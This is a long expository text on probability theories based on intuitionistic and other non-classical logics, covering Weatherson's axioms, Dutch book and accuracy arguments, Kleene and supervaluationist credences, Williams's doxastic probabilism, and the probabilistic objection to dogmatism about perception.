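The chosen logic determines which sentences are logically true or false and which sentences entail others. With classical logic, the functions that satisfy the axioms are exactly the ordinary probability functions. If A and B cannot both be true, P0 gives "A and B" probability 0, so P3 becomes the usual addition rule, Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B). The rule for negation, Pr(A) + Pr(not A) = 1, follows when B is "not A", because P1 gives the classical truth "A or not A" probability 1.

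With intuitionistic logic, the contradiction still gets probability 0, but P1 no longer applies to "A or not A". Pr(A) + Pr(not A) still equals Pr(A or not A), but this total can fall below 1. A function that obeys the four axioms relative to intuitionistic logic is an intuitionistic probability function. Everything valid in intuitionistic logic is also valid in classical logic, so every classical probability function is also an intuitionistic one.

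One way to build such a function is to put weights on the states of a Kripke model and define the probability of a sentence as the total weight of the states that support it. In the three-state model, let each state have weight 1/3.

| Sentence | States that support it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| p | 2 | 1/3 |
| not p | 3 | 1/3 |
| p or not p | 2 and 3 | 2/3 |
| p and not p | none | 0 |
| not not (p or not p) | 1, 2 and 3 | 1 |

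In his doctoral thesis, *On Uncertainty*, Weatherson (1998) interprets the combined weight of a state and all its successors as the probability that inquiry will reach that state. The weight of a single state is then the probability that inquiry reaches that state and stops there. In the example, the agent assigns a probability of 1/3 each to finding out that p, finding out that not p, and never finding out.

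On this account, she can become more confident in p without becoming less confident in "not p". Suppose a new witness makes it more likely that someone will establish p, and half the weight of state 1 moves to state 2. Her credence in p rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and her credence in "not p" stays at 1/3. Weatherson points out that a coin toss is different, because any evidence that the coin landed heads is evidence that it did not land tails. An agent with no evidence about p can put all the weight on state 1, which gives both p and "not p" a credence of 0.

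### Why the usual axioms are too weak

Textbooks often replace P2 with the requirement that logically equivalent sentences have the same probability, and P3 with an addition rule that applies only to sentences that cannot both be true. In classical logic, these apparently weaker conditions imply P2 and P3 when combined with P0 and P1. The usual proof of P2 divides B into the case where A is true and the case where A is not, so it relies on excluded middle for A.

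Weatherson uses a four-state model to show that intuitionists need P2, because it doesn't follow from P0, P1, P3 and the rule about equivalent sentences. Inquiry starts in state 1. It may move to state 2, which supports "not p", or to state 3 and possibly from there to state 4, which supports p. The states have weights of 0.2, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6, which add up to 1, and a sentence's probability is the total weight of the states that support it. Only state 4 supports p, so p has a probability of 0.6. States 3 and 4 both support "not not p", which therefore has a probability of 0.5. Since p entails "not not p", this function violates P2, but it satisfies the other rules. The negative weight never gives a sentence a negative probability, because state 4 supports every sentence that state 3 supports.

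To show that P3 is also needed, he uses a function that gives probability 1 to everything that follows from "p or q" and 0 to everything else, where p and q are unrelated sentences. An agent with these credences is certain of "p or q" but gives 0 to p and 0 to q. P3 rules this out, because 0 + 0 is not 1 + 0. The weaker addition rule does not, because it applies only to sentences that exclude each other, and p and q could both be true. A classical reasoner could rewrite "p or q" as "p, or else q and not p", whose two parts exclude each other, and apply the weaker rule to those. In intuitionistic logic the two sentences are not equivalent, since someone may have a proof of q and no way of settling p.

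### Ignorance, evidence and the future

Critics of Bayesianism often complain that it cannot represent complete ignorance. A credence of 1/2 is a poor candidate, because someone who knows nothing about a car's colour could give 1/2 to "red" on the grounds that the car is either red or not red, or 1/3 on the grounds that it is red, blue or some other colour. The statistician Glenn Shafer and others let a person with no evidence about p give 0 to both p and "not p". They still require her to be certain of "p or not p", so they have to give up the addition rule. Weatherson prefers to keep the rule and give up the certainty. He finds the rule plausible, and its supposed counterexamples are all cases in which people want to give low credences to both a claim and its negation.

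Weatherson also argues that some of these critics hold views that fit intuitionistic logic better than classical logic. Shafer thinks degrees of belief should be proportional to evidence, so a person without evidence for p should give it 0. Weatherson regards this as a form of verificationism, which does not separate a claim's truth from the possibility of verifying it, and he observes that philosophers with such views often judge arguments by intuitionistic standards. The economist George Shackle was an anti-realist about the future. He thought there were no facts about it yet, and he gave no positive probability to any claim about it. Weatherson thinks Shackle reached his anti-realism by a bad argument about free will. But he suggests that anyone who is an anti-realist about the future should follow the philosopher Michael Dummett and deny that "p or not p" is already true of future events,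 which leaves no certainty to divide between p and "not p".

Intuitionists can also answer the many arguments for classical probability in the same way, by objecting that the arguments assume classical logic. A critic who accepts classical logic but rejects the addition rule has to find a separate mistake in each argument.

These considerations give people who have already rejected classical probability a reason to prefer Weatherson's alternative to their own, but give others little reason to change. Weatherson himself did not accept the view in his thesis. He called the defeat of verificationism "one of the great successes of twentieth-century philosophy", and he thought that anti-realism about the future would have to extend, implausibly, to the past. He preferred to represent an ignorant person's opinion with a set of classical probability functions, and ranked intuitionistic probability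 second.

### Bets that pay only when somebody finds out

A more general motive comes from Gilbert Harman, who observed that a bet on p pays out when people discover that p is true, not when p becomes true. Weatherson illustrates this with bets on whether O. J. Simpson murdered his wife. A criminal jury acquitted Simpson, and a civil jury later held him liable. Weatherson remarks that, if one takes the Californian legal system literally, the probability that he did it lies between one-half and one. But he thinks it could be sensible to pay less than 50 cents for a one-dollar bet on either answer, because conclusive proof may never emerge. He supposes that the winner also receives interest from the day of the bet, so that the delay doesn't affect the price.

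Suppose a bettor thinks guilt is 70% likely and sees only an even chance that anyone will ever establish the truth, whatever it is. She would pay 35 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if guilt is established, and 15 cents for the same bet on innocence. A bookmaker who bought both bets from her would spend 50 cents but collect a dollar only if the question were settled, so he would have no guaranteed profit. Insisting that one of the two bets must pay assumes excluded middle, which, as Harman pointed out, is the principle in dispute.

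The example does not refute classical probability, however. The bettor's prices follow from ordinary credences of 0.7 in guilt and 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 in someone's establishing guilt. Weights on Kripke states are an ordinary probability distribution over the points at which inquiry might end. A classical Bayesian can therefore accept every number in the three-state example and say that 1/3 is the agent's credence in discovering p, which is separate from her credence in p. People who define credences as betting prices cannot give this reply, and Weatherson aims the argument at them. Harman, by contrast, argued that philosophers who explain the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" in terms of probability would end up with intuitionistic logic, and he took this to be a reason against their project.

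### The Dutch book theorem

Weatherson turned the idea about bets into a Dutch book argument for his axioms. He imagines an agent who values lists of one-dollar bets. She is incoherent if she values one list less than another even though the first is sure to pay at least as much. He proves that her valuations are coherent if and only if her credences form an intuitionistic probability function.

In one direction, he finds a suitable pair of lists for each axiom she might break. For example, she breaks P3 if her credences are 0.3 in A, 0.4 in B, 0.5 in "A or B" and 0.1 in "A and B". She then values a pair of bets on A and on B at 70 cents, but a pair on "A or B" and on "A and B" at 60 cents. The two pairs always pay the same amount: nothing when neither A nor B is known, one dollar when only one is, and two dollars when both are. The four-state model with a negative weight also fails, because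 the agent values a bet on p at 60 cents and a bet on "not not p" at 50 cents, although the second bet pays whenever the first does.

For the other direction, take any list of three bets. It always pays the same as a list of bets on "at least one of the three sentences is true", "at least two are true" and "all three are true". Weatherson uses P3 repeatedly to show that the credences in the two lists have the same sum, and he extends this to lists of any length. Suppose that one list always pays at least as much as another. For each number n, the claim that at least n bets on the lower-paying list win entails the same claim about the higher-paying list. By P2, the agent's credence in each claim about the higher-paying list is at least as high as her credence in the matching claim about the lower-paying list, so she values the higher-paying list at least as much.

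The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- A bet on A becomes worth a dollar when A becomes known, and may never do so.
- Everyone is honest and good at logic, so when a bet on B wins, a bet on anything that B entails wins too.
- A bet on "A or B" wins only when a bet on A wins or a bet on B wins.
- The agent values a list of bets at the sum of her credences in the sentences.

Weatherson calls the assumption about sums "obviously unrealistic and economically suspect". At best, a credence measures what a bet is worth to someone who keeps it, which may differ from the price at which she would trade it. The assumption about "or" is also questionable. Detectives can establish that one of two brothers committed a crime without finding out which, and most people would then expect a bet on "one of them did it" to pay. In his thesis, Weatherson allows for something similar with lotteries, where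 people know before the draw that some ticket will win. He represents this with a starting state of weight 0, so "some ticket will win" gets probability 1 although no single ticket does.

The assumption that everyone is good at logic matters most for mathematics. Hacking's bookmaker may use only the logical facts the agent knows, but Weatherson's theorem guarantees that bets pay out according to every intuitionistic entailment, however hard it is to see.

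### Learning from evidence

Weatherson keeps the usual formula for credences given evidence. On a Kripke model, conditionalising on B means deleting every state that does not support B and scaling up the remaining weights to sum to 1. In the three-state example, learning p leaves only state 2, which raises the credence in p from 1/3 to 1. A later defence of dogmatism about perception relies on how these credence functions behave under conditionalisation.

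In the thesis he had trouble finding a justification for the formula. He pictures a credence of 1/3 in A and 1/3 in "not A" as an urn with equal numbers of black, white and red marbles. Drawing a black marble makes A true, a white one makes "not A" true, and the agent does not know what a red one would do. When she learns A, she can discard the white marbles, but it is unclear what to do with the red ones. If she keeps them all, her credence in A after learning A is only 1/2. If she discards them all, she is assuming that only a black marble could make A true, which she did not know.

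Weatherson also considered a cautious rule, under which the learner's new credence in B is the lowest proportion of B marbles that might remain. If half the black marbles and half the red ones make B true, and the others make "not B" true, this rule gives 1/3 to B, 1/3 to "not B" and 1 to "B or not B", which violates P3. Deleting states from a Kripke model avoids these results, but Weatherson had no decisive argument for scaling up the remaining weights rather than moving each deleted state's weight to the nearest remaining state. An intuitionist might reply that people always learn a fact by some method, and that the method is further evidence. Weatherson thought this reply might excuse the theory from having a general rule for learning.

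### The earlier theory of Morgan and Leblanc

Charles Morgan and Hugues Leblanc had already developed a probability theory based on intuitionistic logic. As Weatherson describes it, they imagine a machine that contains an unknown, possibly inconsistent set of sentences. The probability of A given B is the most that someone would pay for a one-dollar bet that the machine's sentences, together with B, entail A. In *Probability theory, intuitionism, semantics, and the Dutch book argument* (1983), Morgan and Leblanc compared the theory with classical probability, identified two of its constraints as non-classical and tried to justify them.

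Morgan and Leblanc's axioms imply that further evidence can never lower a probability. This makes sense for a bet on entailment, since whatever follows from some premises still follows when one adds more, but it makes little sense for belief. A person who has read a forecast of dry weather should become less confident in it when she sees rain on the window. Weatherson derives a stranger result by adding the principle that contradictions have probability 0 given any consistent evidence. One of the axioms equates the probability of "if A then B" given C with the probability of B given both A and C. Intuitionists commonly define "not A" as "if A, then a contradiction", so "not A" has probability 0 given any evidence consistent with A. For example, a cloudless sky is consistent with later rain, so the probability that it will stay dry, given a cloudless sky, would be 0. Weatherson acknowledges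 that Morgan and Leblanc did not offer their theory as an account of reasonable belief. The added principle also suits their bets less well, because the machine's sentences may be inconsistent and so entail a contradiction.

Leblanc later worked on unconditional probabilities. In *Absolute probability functions for intuitionistic propositional logic*, Roeper and Leblanc (1999) gave constraints under which a sentence is provable in the logic exactly when every probability function gives it probability 1. *Probabilistic Epistemic Updates on Algebras* (2016) reports that there is no consensus on what an intuitionistic probability function should be, but treats Weatherson's conditions as necessary.

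### Intuitionistic probability and the digit of pi

Weatherson's paper does not discuss whether his axioms permit doubt about a claim like D, that the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd. The following argument is not his, but it uses only his axioms and standard facts about intuitionistic arithmetic. If the digit is odd, a finite calculation with whole numbers will show it, for example by bounding pi between two fractions whose decimal expansions agree up to that place. Intuitionists accept every step of such a calculation, so the axioms of arithmetic entail D in intuitionistic logic too. By P2, an agent who is certain of those axioms must then be certain of D, just as in the classical case. If the digit is even, the same reasoning gives "not D" a probability of 1, and P3 then gives D a probability of 0. The argument does not use excluded middle, so giving up that principle does not make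 room for doubt about D.

A state in a Kripke model supports everything that follows from what it supports, whether or not anyone has worked it out. If the digit is odd, a state that supports the axioms of arithmetic already supports D, and no later state can support "not D". Kripke models can suggest otherwise because, according to *Intuitionistic Dynamic Logic*, a state is usually interpreted as containing all the theorems that people have proved up to some time. Under that interpretation, someone who has not yet calculated the digit seems to be in state 1 of the three-state model, with D and "not D" as possible discoveries.

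In a similar case, Weatherson argues in his thesis that intuitionists can assert that 5,691,364,391 is either prime or not prime without being able to say which, because they have a method for finding out. He concludes that an agent may reasonably give probability 1 to "A or not A" without giving 1 to either part. For the digit, the starting state would have weight 0 and each answer would have weight 1/2. Such a model is possible if D is an atomic sentence and the model leaves out the axioms of arithmetic. But a classical agent can also have a credence of 0.5 in D if she treats it as atomic, as Garber proposed. In both cases, the agent can doubt D because the model omits its connection to arithmetic.

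Using intuitionistic logic hardly reduces how much pure logic an agent must know, either. Valery Glivenko proved in 1929 that if A is a classical tautology, then "not not A" is an intuitionistic theorem. An intuitionistic agent must therefore be certain of the double negation of every classical tautology, including those whose truth tables have 2¹⁰⁰ rows. As far as anyone knows, testing whether a sentence is an intuitionistic theorem is also harder in general than testing whether it is a classical tautology.

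Goldbach's conjecture allows somewhat more freedom, because no known finite calculation is sure to settle it. If it is false, a finite check of some even number refutes it in intuitionistic arithmetic. If the standard classical axioms of arithmetic prove it, intuitionistic arithmetic proves it too, by a known result about statements of this form. In either case, an agent who is certain of arithmetic must have a credence of 0 or 1, whichever logic she uses. Classical and intuitionistic probability differ here only if the axioms neither prove nor refute the conjecture. A classical agent may then give it 0.7 and its negation 0.3, and an intuitionistic agent may either do the same or give 0.3 to each.

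### Logics that restore excluded middle for some claims

Recent work looks for logics in which excluded middle fails in some cases and holds in others. Basu and Jain (2025), in *Paracomplete Probabilities*, add an operator that marks a sentence as undetermined because evidence about it is missing. Excluded middle can fail in their logic, but "p, or not p, or evidence about p is missing" is always true. If p and "not p" each have a probability of 1/3, the probability that evidence about p is missing must be at least 1/3. It can be higher, since some evidence for p can exist while other evidence is missing. Basu and Jain also prove versions of Bayes' rule and the law of total probability for this logic.

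Borja Macías, Coniglio and Hernández-Tello (2026), in *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities*, use an operator that marks information about a sentence as reliable. A marked sentence obeys excluded middle, and a contradiction about it entails everything, as in classical logic. Their model case is a mathematical conjecture. They write that a person may have no idea whether it is true but knows that it is either true or false, not both, and that a proof or refutation will settle it permanently. An intuitionist would accept this about D but not about Goldbach's conjecture. In the paper's system, anyone certain that D deserves the mark must have credences in D and "not D" that add up to 1. If D is atomic, she may still choose 0.5, 0.9 or 0.01 for it, as Garber's agent may.

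## Probability built on other non-classical logics

Some people doubt excluded middle because of vagueness rather than missing proofs. In *Probability and nonclassical logic*, Williams (2013) gives the example of Patchy, a colour swatch on the border between red and orange. Many people feel there is no fact of the matter about whether Patchy is red, and some conclude that "Patchy is red or Patchy is not red" is not true. Classical probability theory still requires them to be certain of that sentence. Williams describes a general method for fitting a probability theory to a logic like theirs, which also works for logics designed to handle paradoxes.

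### Credence as expected truth value

The method starts from a list of possible cases. Each case has a weight, and the weights are never negative and add up to 1. In each case every sentence has a truth value, which is a number from 0 to 1. The credence in a sentence is its average truth value, with each case counted according to its weight. If c(w) is the weight of case w and |S|w is the truth value of S in that case, then

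P(S) = the sum, over all cases w, of c(w) × |S|w.

Classical logic has only the truth values 1 and 0, so the sum is the total weight of the cases in which S is true. The functions built this way are exactly the ordinary probability functions. Weighted Kripke models also fit the method if a sentence gets the value 1 at each state that supports it and 0 at every other state.

In Stephen Kleene's logic, a sentence can be true, false or "other", with "other" ranked between false and true. Negation exchanges true and false and leaves "other" unchanged. "A and B" takes the lower status of its two parts, and "A or B" takes the higher. If p is "other", so are "not p", "p or not p" and "p and not p".

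To calculate a credence, one has to replace "other" with a number. Williams chooses the number by asking how confident an omniscient person would be in a sentence with that status. If "other" means neither true nor false, that person would reject the sentence, and the number is 0. If it means both true and false, as some philosophers think paradoxical sentences are, the number is 1. If it means half true, the number is 1/2. The table gives the resulting credences when p is true with weight 0.3, false with weight 0.2 and "other" with weight 0.5.

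| Sentence | "Other" means neither | "Other" means both | "Other" means half true |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| not p | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| p or not p | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| p and not p | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In every column, the first two numbers have the same sum as the last two, as Weatherson's axiom P3 requires. Each reading of "other" also has its own logic, in which A entails B if B's truth value is never lower than A's. His other axioms then hold automatically. P2, for example, holds because an average cannot fall if none of its terms does.

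Paris (2001), in *A note on the Dutch Book method*, proved that Weatherson's four axioms describe exactly the functions this method produces for any logic that meets three conditions. As Williams explains them, the conditions are that all truth values are 0 or 1, "A and B" has the value 1 exactly when both parts do, and "A or B" has the value 0 exactly when both parts do. The result covers intuitionistic logic and the first two readings of "other", but not half-truth.

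*Nonclassical Probability, Convex Hulls, and Dutch Books* (Gil Sanchez, Gyenis and Wroński, 2022) reports a set of axioms for half-truth. The axioms keep P2 and P3, require credences in A and "not A" to add up to 1, and change the rule for dividing a sentence into cases. Classically, P(A) is the sum of P(A and B) and P(A and not B). If A and B are both half true, that sum counts the half-truth of A twice, so the new rule subtracts P(A and not A and B and not B).

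Half-truth also affects learning. Classical conditionalisation removes the cases in which the evidence is false. Williams instead multiplies the weight of each case by the truth value of the evidence in that case, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. In the example, an agent who learns p multiplies the weight of the "other" case by 1/2, which leaves 0.25 before rescaling. Her credence in p rises from 0.55 to only about 0.77, because she still thinks that p may be no more than half true. The usual formula, P(H and E) divided by P(E), can fail badly here. If all the weight is on "other", then p and "p and not p" both have credence 0.5, and the formula would make her certain of a contradiction on learning p. Milne's *Betting on Fuzzy and Many-valued Propositions* defends the multiplication rule with conditional bets that the bookmaker can partly cancel. If the condition is half true, he returns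 half the stake and halves the prize.

### Supervaluationism and belief functions

Supervaluationists hold that a vague word can be made precise in many acceptable ways. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Some acceptable boundaries for "red" include Patchy and others exclude it, so "Patchy is red" is neither true nor false. But every acceptable boundary either includes Patchy or excludes it, so "Patchy is red or Patchy is not red" is true.

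Suppose true sentences have the value 1 and all others have the value 0. With the same weights as before, p gets 0.3, "not p" gets 0.2, "p or not p" gets 1, and "p and not p" gets 0. This breaks P3, since 0.3 + 0.2 does not equal 1 + 0.

These credences form a Dempster–Shafer belief function, the kind that Shafer and others use to represent a lack of evidence. Paris showed, using earlier results by Shafer and Jean-Yves Jaffray, that averages of supervaluationist truth values are exactly the Dempster–Shafer belief functions. These functions obey P0, P1 and P2, but P3 becomes an inequality. For two sentences it is

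P(A or B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B),

and there is a similar inequality for any larger number of sentences. In the example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.5. The difference of 0.5 is the weight of the case in which p is neither true nor false. If all the weight is on that case, the function represents complete ignorance in Shafer's way.

Williams suggests in *Rational Illogicality* that a Dempster–Shafer belief function and an ordinary credence may express the same opinion on different scales. In Williams's example, two people have no evidence about whether Valentin is in the kitchen. One gives the claim a credence of 0.5. The other, who accepts Dempster–Shafer theory, gives 0 to both the claim and its negation. To a Bayesian, a credence of 0 always means rejection, but in Dempster–Shafer theory it can also mean uncertainty, so the two people may be equally uncertain.

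### Bets on borderline cases

Dietz argues that supervaluationism is a counterexample to Weatherson's general definition of probability. The problem appears when the language includes the word "definitely". "Definitely p" is true if p is true, and false if p is false or neither true nor false. On the usual supervaluationist definition, A entails B if B is true whenever A is.

1. p and "definitely p" entail each other, so by P2 they have the same credence. So do "not p" and "definitely not p".
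2. "P or not p" is a logical truth and "p and not p" is a logical falsehood, so by P3 the credences in p and "not p" add up to 1.
3. The credences in "definitely p" and "definitely not p" therefore also add up to 1.

An agent who obeys the axioms must then be certain that Patchy is not a borderline case, which is absurd for a supervaluationist.

Dietz (2010), in *On Generalizing Kolmogorov*, considers which credences a Dutch book argument would support instead. The answer depends on what happens to a bet on p if p is neither true nor false. The table applies three possible rules to the same weights as before.

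| What happens to a one-dollar bet on a sentence that is neither | p | not p | definitely p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bookmaker cancels it (John Cantwell's rule) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| It pays part of the prize, here 50 cents (Milne's rule) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| It pays nothing (Dietz's rule) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Under the first rule, the credence in p is the probability that p is true given that it is either true or false, which is 0.3/0.5. Dietz prefers the third rule because it is the only one that never gives a sentence a higher credence than something it entails. Under the other two, p has a higher credence than "definitely p", which p entails. The third rule leads back to Dempster–Shafer functions, so P3 no longer holds. A supervaluationist who thinks that a person's credences in p and "not p" should add up to 1 will prefer one of the other rules and accept that a sentence can have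 a higher credence than something it entails. *Coherence in the aggregate* (Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, 2015) offers a betting method and a test of coherence for belief functions combined with degrees of truth.

### What the Dutch book and accuracy arguments prove

Williams gives two arguments that a rational person's credences should be averages of truth values. The first, a Dutch book argument, makes the usual assumption that credences are fair prices for one-dollar bets. It also assumes that a bet on a sentence pays a fraction of a dollar equal to the sentence's truth value. Paris proved that, on these assumptions, a set of bets can guarantee an agent a loss if and only if her credences are not a weighted average of the truth values in the possible cases.

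The second argument concerns accuracy, which is the closeness of credences to truth values. The philosopher James Joyce argued that if credences break the classical axioms, some other credences are more accurate in every possible case. Williams, in *Gradational accuracy and nonclassical semantics*, extends this result to other logics, showing that if credences are not a weighted average of truth values, some alternative is closer to the truth in every case. The argument assumes a suitable measure of accuracy, and that it is a fault to hold credences when others are certain to be more accurate. Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, extends an older argument by Dennis Lindley to logics with truth values 0 and 1. Molinari concludes that an agent avoids this fault only if a particular transformation turns her credences into a probability function, possibly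 a non-classical one.

Both arguments depend on the list of cases. Suppose, for example, that an agent has credence 0.3 in p and 0.2 in "not p". If p must be true or false, a bookmaker can pay her 50 cents in total for a one-dollar bet on each and be sure of collecting a dollar. The next table compares the total squared error of her two credences with that of 0.55 in p and 0.45 in "not p". Lower error means greater accuracy.

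| Case | Credences 0.3 and 0.2 | Credences 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| p is true | 0.53 | 0.405 |
| p is false | 0.73 | 0.605 |
| p is neither, so both sentences have the value 0 | 0.13 | 0.505 |

If only the first two cases are possible, the second pair of credences is certain to be more accurate. If the third is also possible, the first pair may be much more accurate, and the bookmaker may lose his 50 cents. The theorems do not determine whether the third case is possible. A classical logician will leave it out and a follower of Kleene will include it, so each can use the same theorem to defend a different probability theory, and neither argument can persuade someone to change logics.

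The two arguments can also conflict. Suppose an omniscient person would give a half-true sentence a credence of 0.5, but bookmakers pay nothing on it. A credence of 0.5 in "p and not p" could then be faultless in terms of accuracy and still expose the agent to a Dutch book. Williams observes that the conflict disappears if bets pay whatever credence an omniscient person would have, but he leaves open whether there is a reason they must.

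Gil Sanchez and colleagues question the assumption that a fair price for a bet is the agent's credence times the full payout. They describe a bet that pays $12 if x is true, $6 if it is half true and nothing if it is false. The agent's credence in x is 1/3, so by assumption a fair price is $4. In classical logic one could check this price by calculating the expected payout, but that isn't possible here because her credence in x does not show how likely she thinks x is to be half true.

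Their first solution is to give the agent a separate credence for each truth value. If she gives 1/4 to "x is true" and 1/6 to "x is half true", her expected payout is $3 + $1, which justifies the price of $4. Their second solution uses bets on whether a sentence has a particular truth value, which the agent wins or loses outright. Such bets can reveal mistakes that don't show up in the combined prices. For example, an agent might have credence 3/4 that x is true but only 1/2 that "x or not x" is true, even though "x or not x" is true whenever x is. If she also has credence 1/2 that "x or not x" is half true and 0 that x is half true, her fair price for a one-dollar bet on either sentence is still 75 cents.

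### The liar sentence and uncertainty about which logic is correct

The liar sentence L states that L is not true. In Williams's version of the paradox, L leads to the contradiction "L and not L", and so does "not L". If one of them must hold, as excluded middle requires, the contradiction follows. Ada responds by giving up excluded middle. Since "L or not L" leads to a contradiction, she gives it a credence of 0. Beth keeps classical logic, gives "L or not L" a credence of 1, and instead rejects the assumption that L is true if and only if L.

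A third person listens to both and is convinced that one of them is right, but cannot tell which. She gives "L or not L" a credence of 0.5. Ada and Beth both consider this irrational, because each thinks that rationality requires following the correct logic. If the third person accepts that requirement, she must consider herself irrational too.

Williams thinks the third person's credence is reasonable and that Ada and Beth are wrong about rationality. He compares the case to a disagreement about whether Valentin is in the kitchen or the garden. It would be best to be certain of the truth, but someone who doesn't know where he is can reasonably have a credence of 0.5 in each. Rationality is supposed to guide people who are uncertain, and it cannot do this if it requires them to have already settled the question. Williams calls the liar case one of clear-eyed logical uncertainty, because the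 third person may have followed every step of both arguments, with no calculation left to do, and still be uncertain which logic is correct.

Williams's solution, doxastic probabilism, still averages truth values, but only over the cases that the agent herself regards as possible. The third person gives a weight of 0.5 to a case that fits Ada's view, where "L or not L" has the value 0, and 0.5 to a case that fits Beth's, where it has the value 1, so the average is 0.5. The accuracy argument supports this version directly. An agent has a reason to change her credences if others are more accurate in every case she takes seriously. If they are more accurate only in every case that classical logic allows, and she takes other cases seriously, she may have no such reason. Someone who is sure of classical logic must still have classical credences, but because she is sure of it, not because it is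 correct.

This is close to Hacking's idea of personal possibility, except that Hacking excludes only what the agent knows to be false, while Williams excludes whatever the agent is certain is false, even if the agent is mistaken. On Williams's view, a mathematician who is certain of a theorem because of a subtly faulty proof must give it a credence of 1. Hacking's axioms do not require this, because she does not know the theorem.

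Williams's norm also applies to people who are only fairly confident in a logical rule. In one example, Sally has read Vann McGee's apparent counterexamples to modus ponens and is 0.8 confident that the rule is valid. She is certain of A and of "if A then C", but her credence in C is 0.5. The cases where modus ponens is valid have a total weight of 0.8, and C must be true in all of them, so her credence in C should be at least 0.8. Some philosophers propose that logic constrains a person's beliefs only when a logical fact is obvious or she knows it. Williams argues that this is not enough to explain Sally's mistake, since she does not recognise modus ponens as valid.

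Williams's standard can still be hard to apply to oneself, because the proof that more accurate credences exist does not always show how to find them. The proof can also rely on a fixed-point theorem of Brouwer's that intuitionists would not accept in this form. A person who takes intuitionistic mathematics seriously may therefore be irrational by this standard and have no way to discover it. Williams accepts this. He takes "irrational" to mean that the usual tools for dealing with uncertainty will not work on her credences, whether or not she can tell.

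### Whether these theories allow doubt about a digit

The claim D, that the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is odd, is neither vague nor paradoxical, so there is no obvious reason to give weight to cases in which it is "other". Suppose D is true and an agent is certain of the axioms of arithmetic. If "other" means neither or half true, she gives weight only to cases where the axioms have the value 1. Modus ponens preserves the value 1 in Kleene's tables. Since D can be derived from the axioms by calculation, it has the value 1 in all these cases, and her credence in D must be 1.

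Under supervaluationism, anyone who is certain of the axioms must also be certain of D, because the theory keeps every classical entailment between ordinary sentences. The same is true of Dempster–Shafer functions, because they obey P2. They can give 0 to D, 0 to "not D" and 1 to "D or not D", which may seem to suit someone who has no idea what the digit is, but they can't do this if that person is certain of the axioms.

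If the truth value "other" means "both true and false", modus ponens can fail when one of its premises has that value. This allows at most for doubt about whether some claims of arithmetic are both true and false. Someone who is unsure of a digit only because they have not calculated it need not have that doubt.

Doxastic probabilism does allow her to be uncertain. For Williams, a case can be any assignment of truth values to sentences, including one that no logic permits. She can therefore regard two cases as possible, with the axioms true in both but D true in one and false in the other. If she weights them equally, her credence is 0.5 in D, 0.5 in "not D" and 1 in "D or not D". Every truth value here is 1 or 0, and excluded middle holds in both cases. She can doubt D because she counts an impossible case as possible, not because she uses a non-classical logic.

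But her norm does not determine the weights, so a credence of 0.9 in D is equally acceptable. Williams also points out that the constraints weaken as an agent takes more kinds of case seriously. If the agent rules out no assignment of truth values, her credences about the digit are as unconstrained as those of the child in Hacking's theory who has not learned which numbers are odd.

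## The Bayesian objection to dogmatism about perception

Philosophers' most sustained use of intuitionistic probability has been outside mathematics, in a dispute about what people can learn from their senses. Critics of dogmatism about perception argue that it conflicts with the probability axioms. Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, reply that the argument fails against anyone who even slightly doubts classical logic. They use "logical uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about which logic is correct, not about unproved claims.

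### Pryor's dogmatism

James Pryor set out dogmatism in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist* (2000). On this view, if a wall looks red to someone, that can be enough to justify her in believing it is red. Miller (2016), in *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist*, calls such justification immediate and underminable. It is immediate because it does not rest on her justification for believing anything else, such as that her eyes are reliable. It is underminable because she would lose it if she had good reason to think a red lamp was shining on the wall. She needs no reason to think the lighting is normal, as long as she has no reason to suspect it isn't.

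Miller contrasts dogmatists with inferentialists, who think that beliefs about the outside world always depend on an inference. On the inferentialist view, someone who believes a wall is red because it looks red also needs justification for a further premise, such as that walls that look red usually are red. Inferentialists have to explain where that justification comes from, and it is hard to see how she could get it without first trusting her eyes. Dogmatists avoid this problem, which is much of the appeal of their view. In *The Perils of Dogmatism*, Wright (2007) describes dogmatism as a neo-Moorean answer to scepticism, after G. E. Moore, who claimed to prove that there is an external world by holding up his hands.

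If the wall is red, it is not a white wall under a red lamp. Someone who is justified in believing that the wall is red, and who sees that this follows, would seem to be justified in believing that it is not a white wall under a red lamp. On this view, surprisingly, she can therefore get a reason to dismiss that possibility just by looking at the wall, although a white wall under a red lamp would have looked the same.

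### The objection of Cohen and White

Stewart Cohen and Roger White argued that probability theory does not allow people to learn in this way. In *Problems for Dogmatism* (2006), White concluded that an appearance justifies a person's belief only if she has independent justification for denying the sceptical alternatives, which are hypotheses on which the belief is false but things would look the same to her.

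Let p be a claim about her surroundings and let A be "it appears that p". Let M, for "misleading", be "A and not p". The claim that dogmatists think she can learn by looking is "not M", or "not both A and not p". With classical probability, learning A cannot raise her credence in it:

1. M entails A, so "M and A" is equivalent to M. Hence P(M given A) = P(M)/P(A).
2. P(A) is at most 1, so dividing by it cannot make P(M) smaller. Learning A never lowers her credence in M.
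3. Her credences in M and "not M" add up to 1, both before and after she learns A. Learning A therefore never raises her credence in "not M".

If P(M) is above 0 and P(A) is below 1, her credence in "not M" falls. Suppose P(A) = 0.5 and P(M) = 0.05. Then P(M given A) = 0.05/0.5 = 0.10, so learning A lowers her credence in "not M" from 0.95 to 0.90. The appearance may still be excellent evidence for p itself. Her credence in p is now also 0.90, and it could have been much lower before.

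McBride (2017), in *A Puzzle for Dogmatism*, uses an example to show where the loss comes from. A table is equally likely to be red or white. The light is red with probability 1/3 and white with probability 2/3, independently of the table's colour. A white table in white light never looks red, and the other three combinations are equally likely to make the table look red.

| Hypothesis | Before looking | After the table looks red |
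|---|---|---|
| Red table, red light | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Red table, white light | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| White table, red light | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| White table, white light | 1/3 | 0 |

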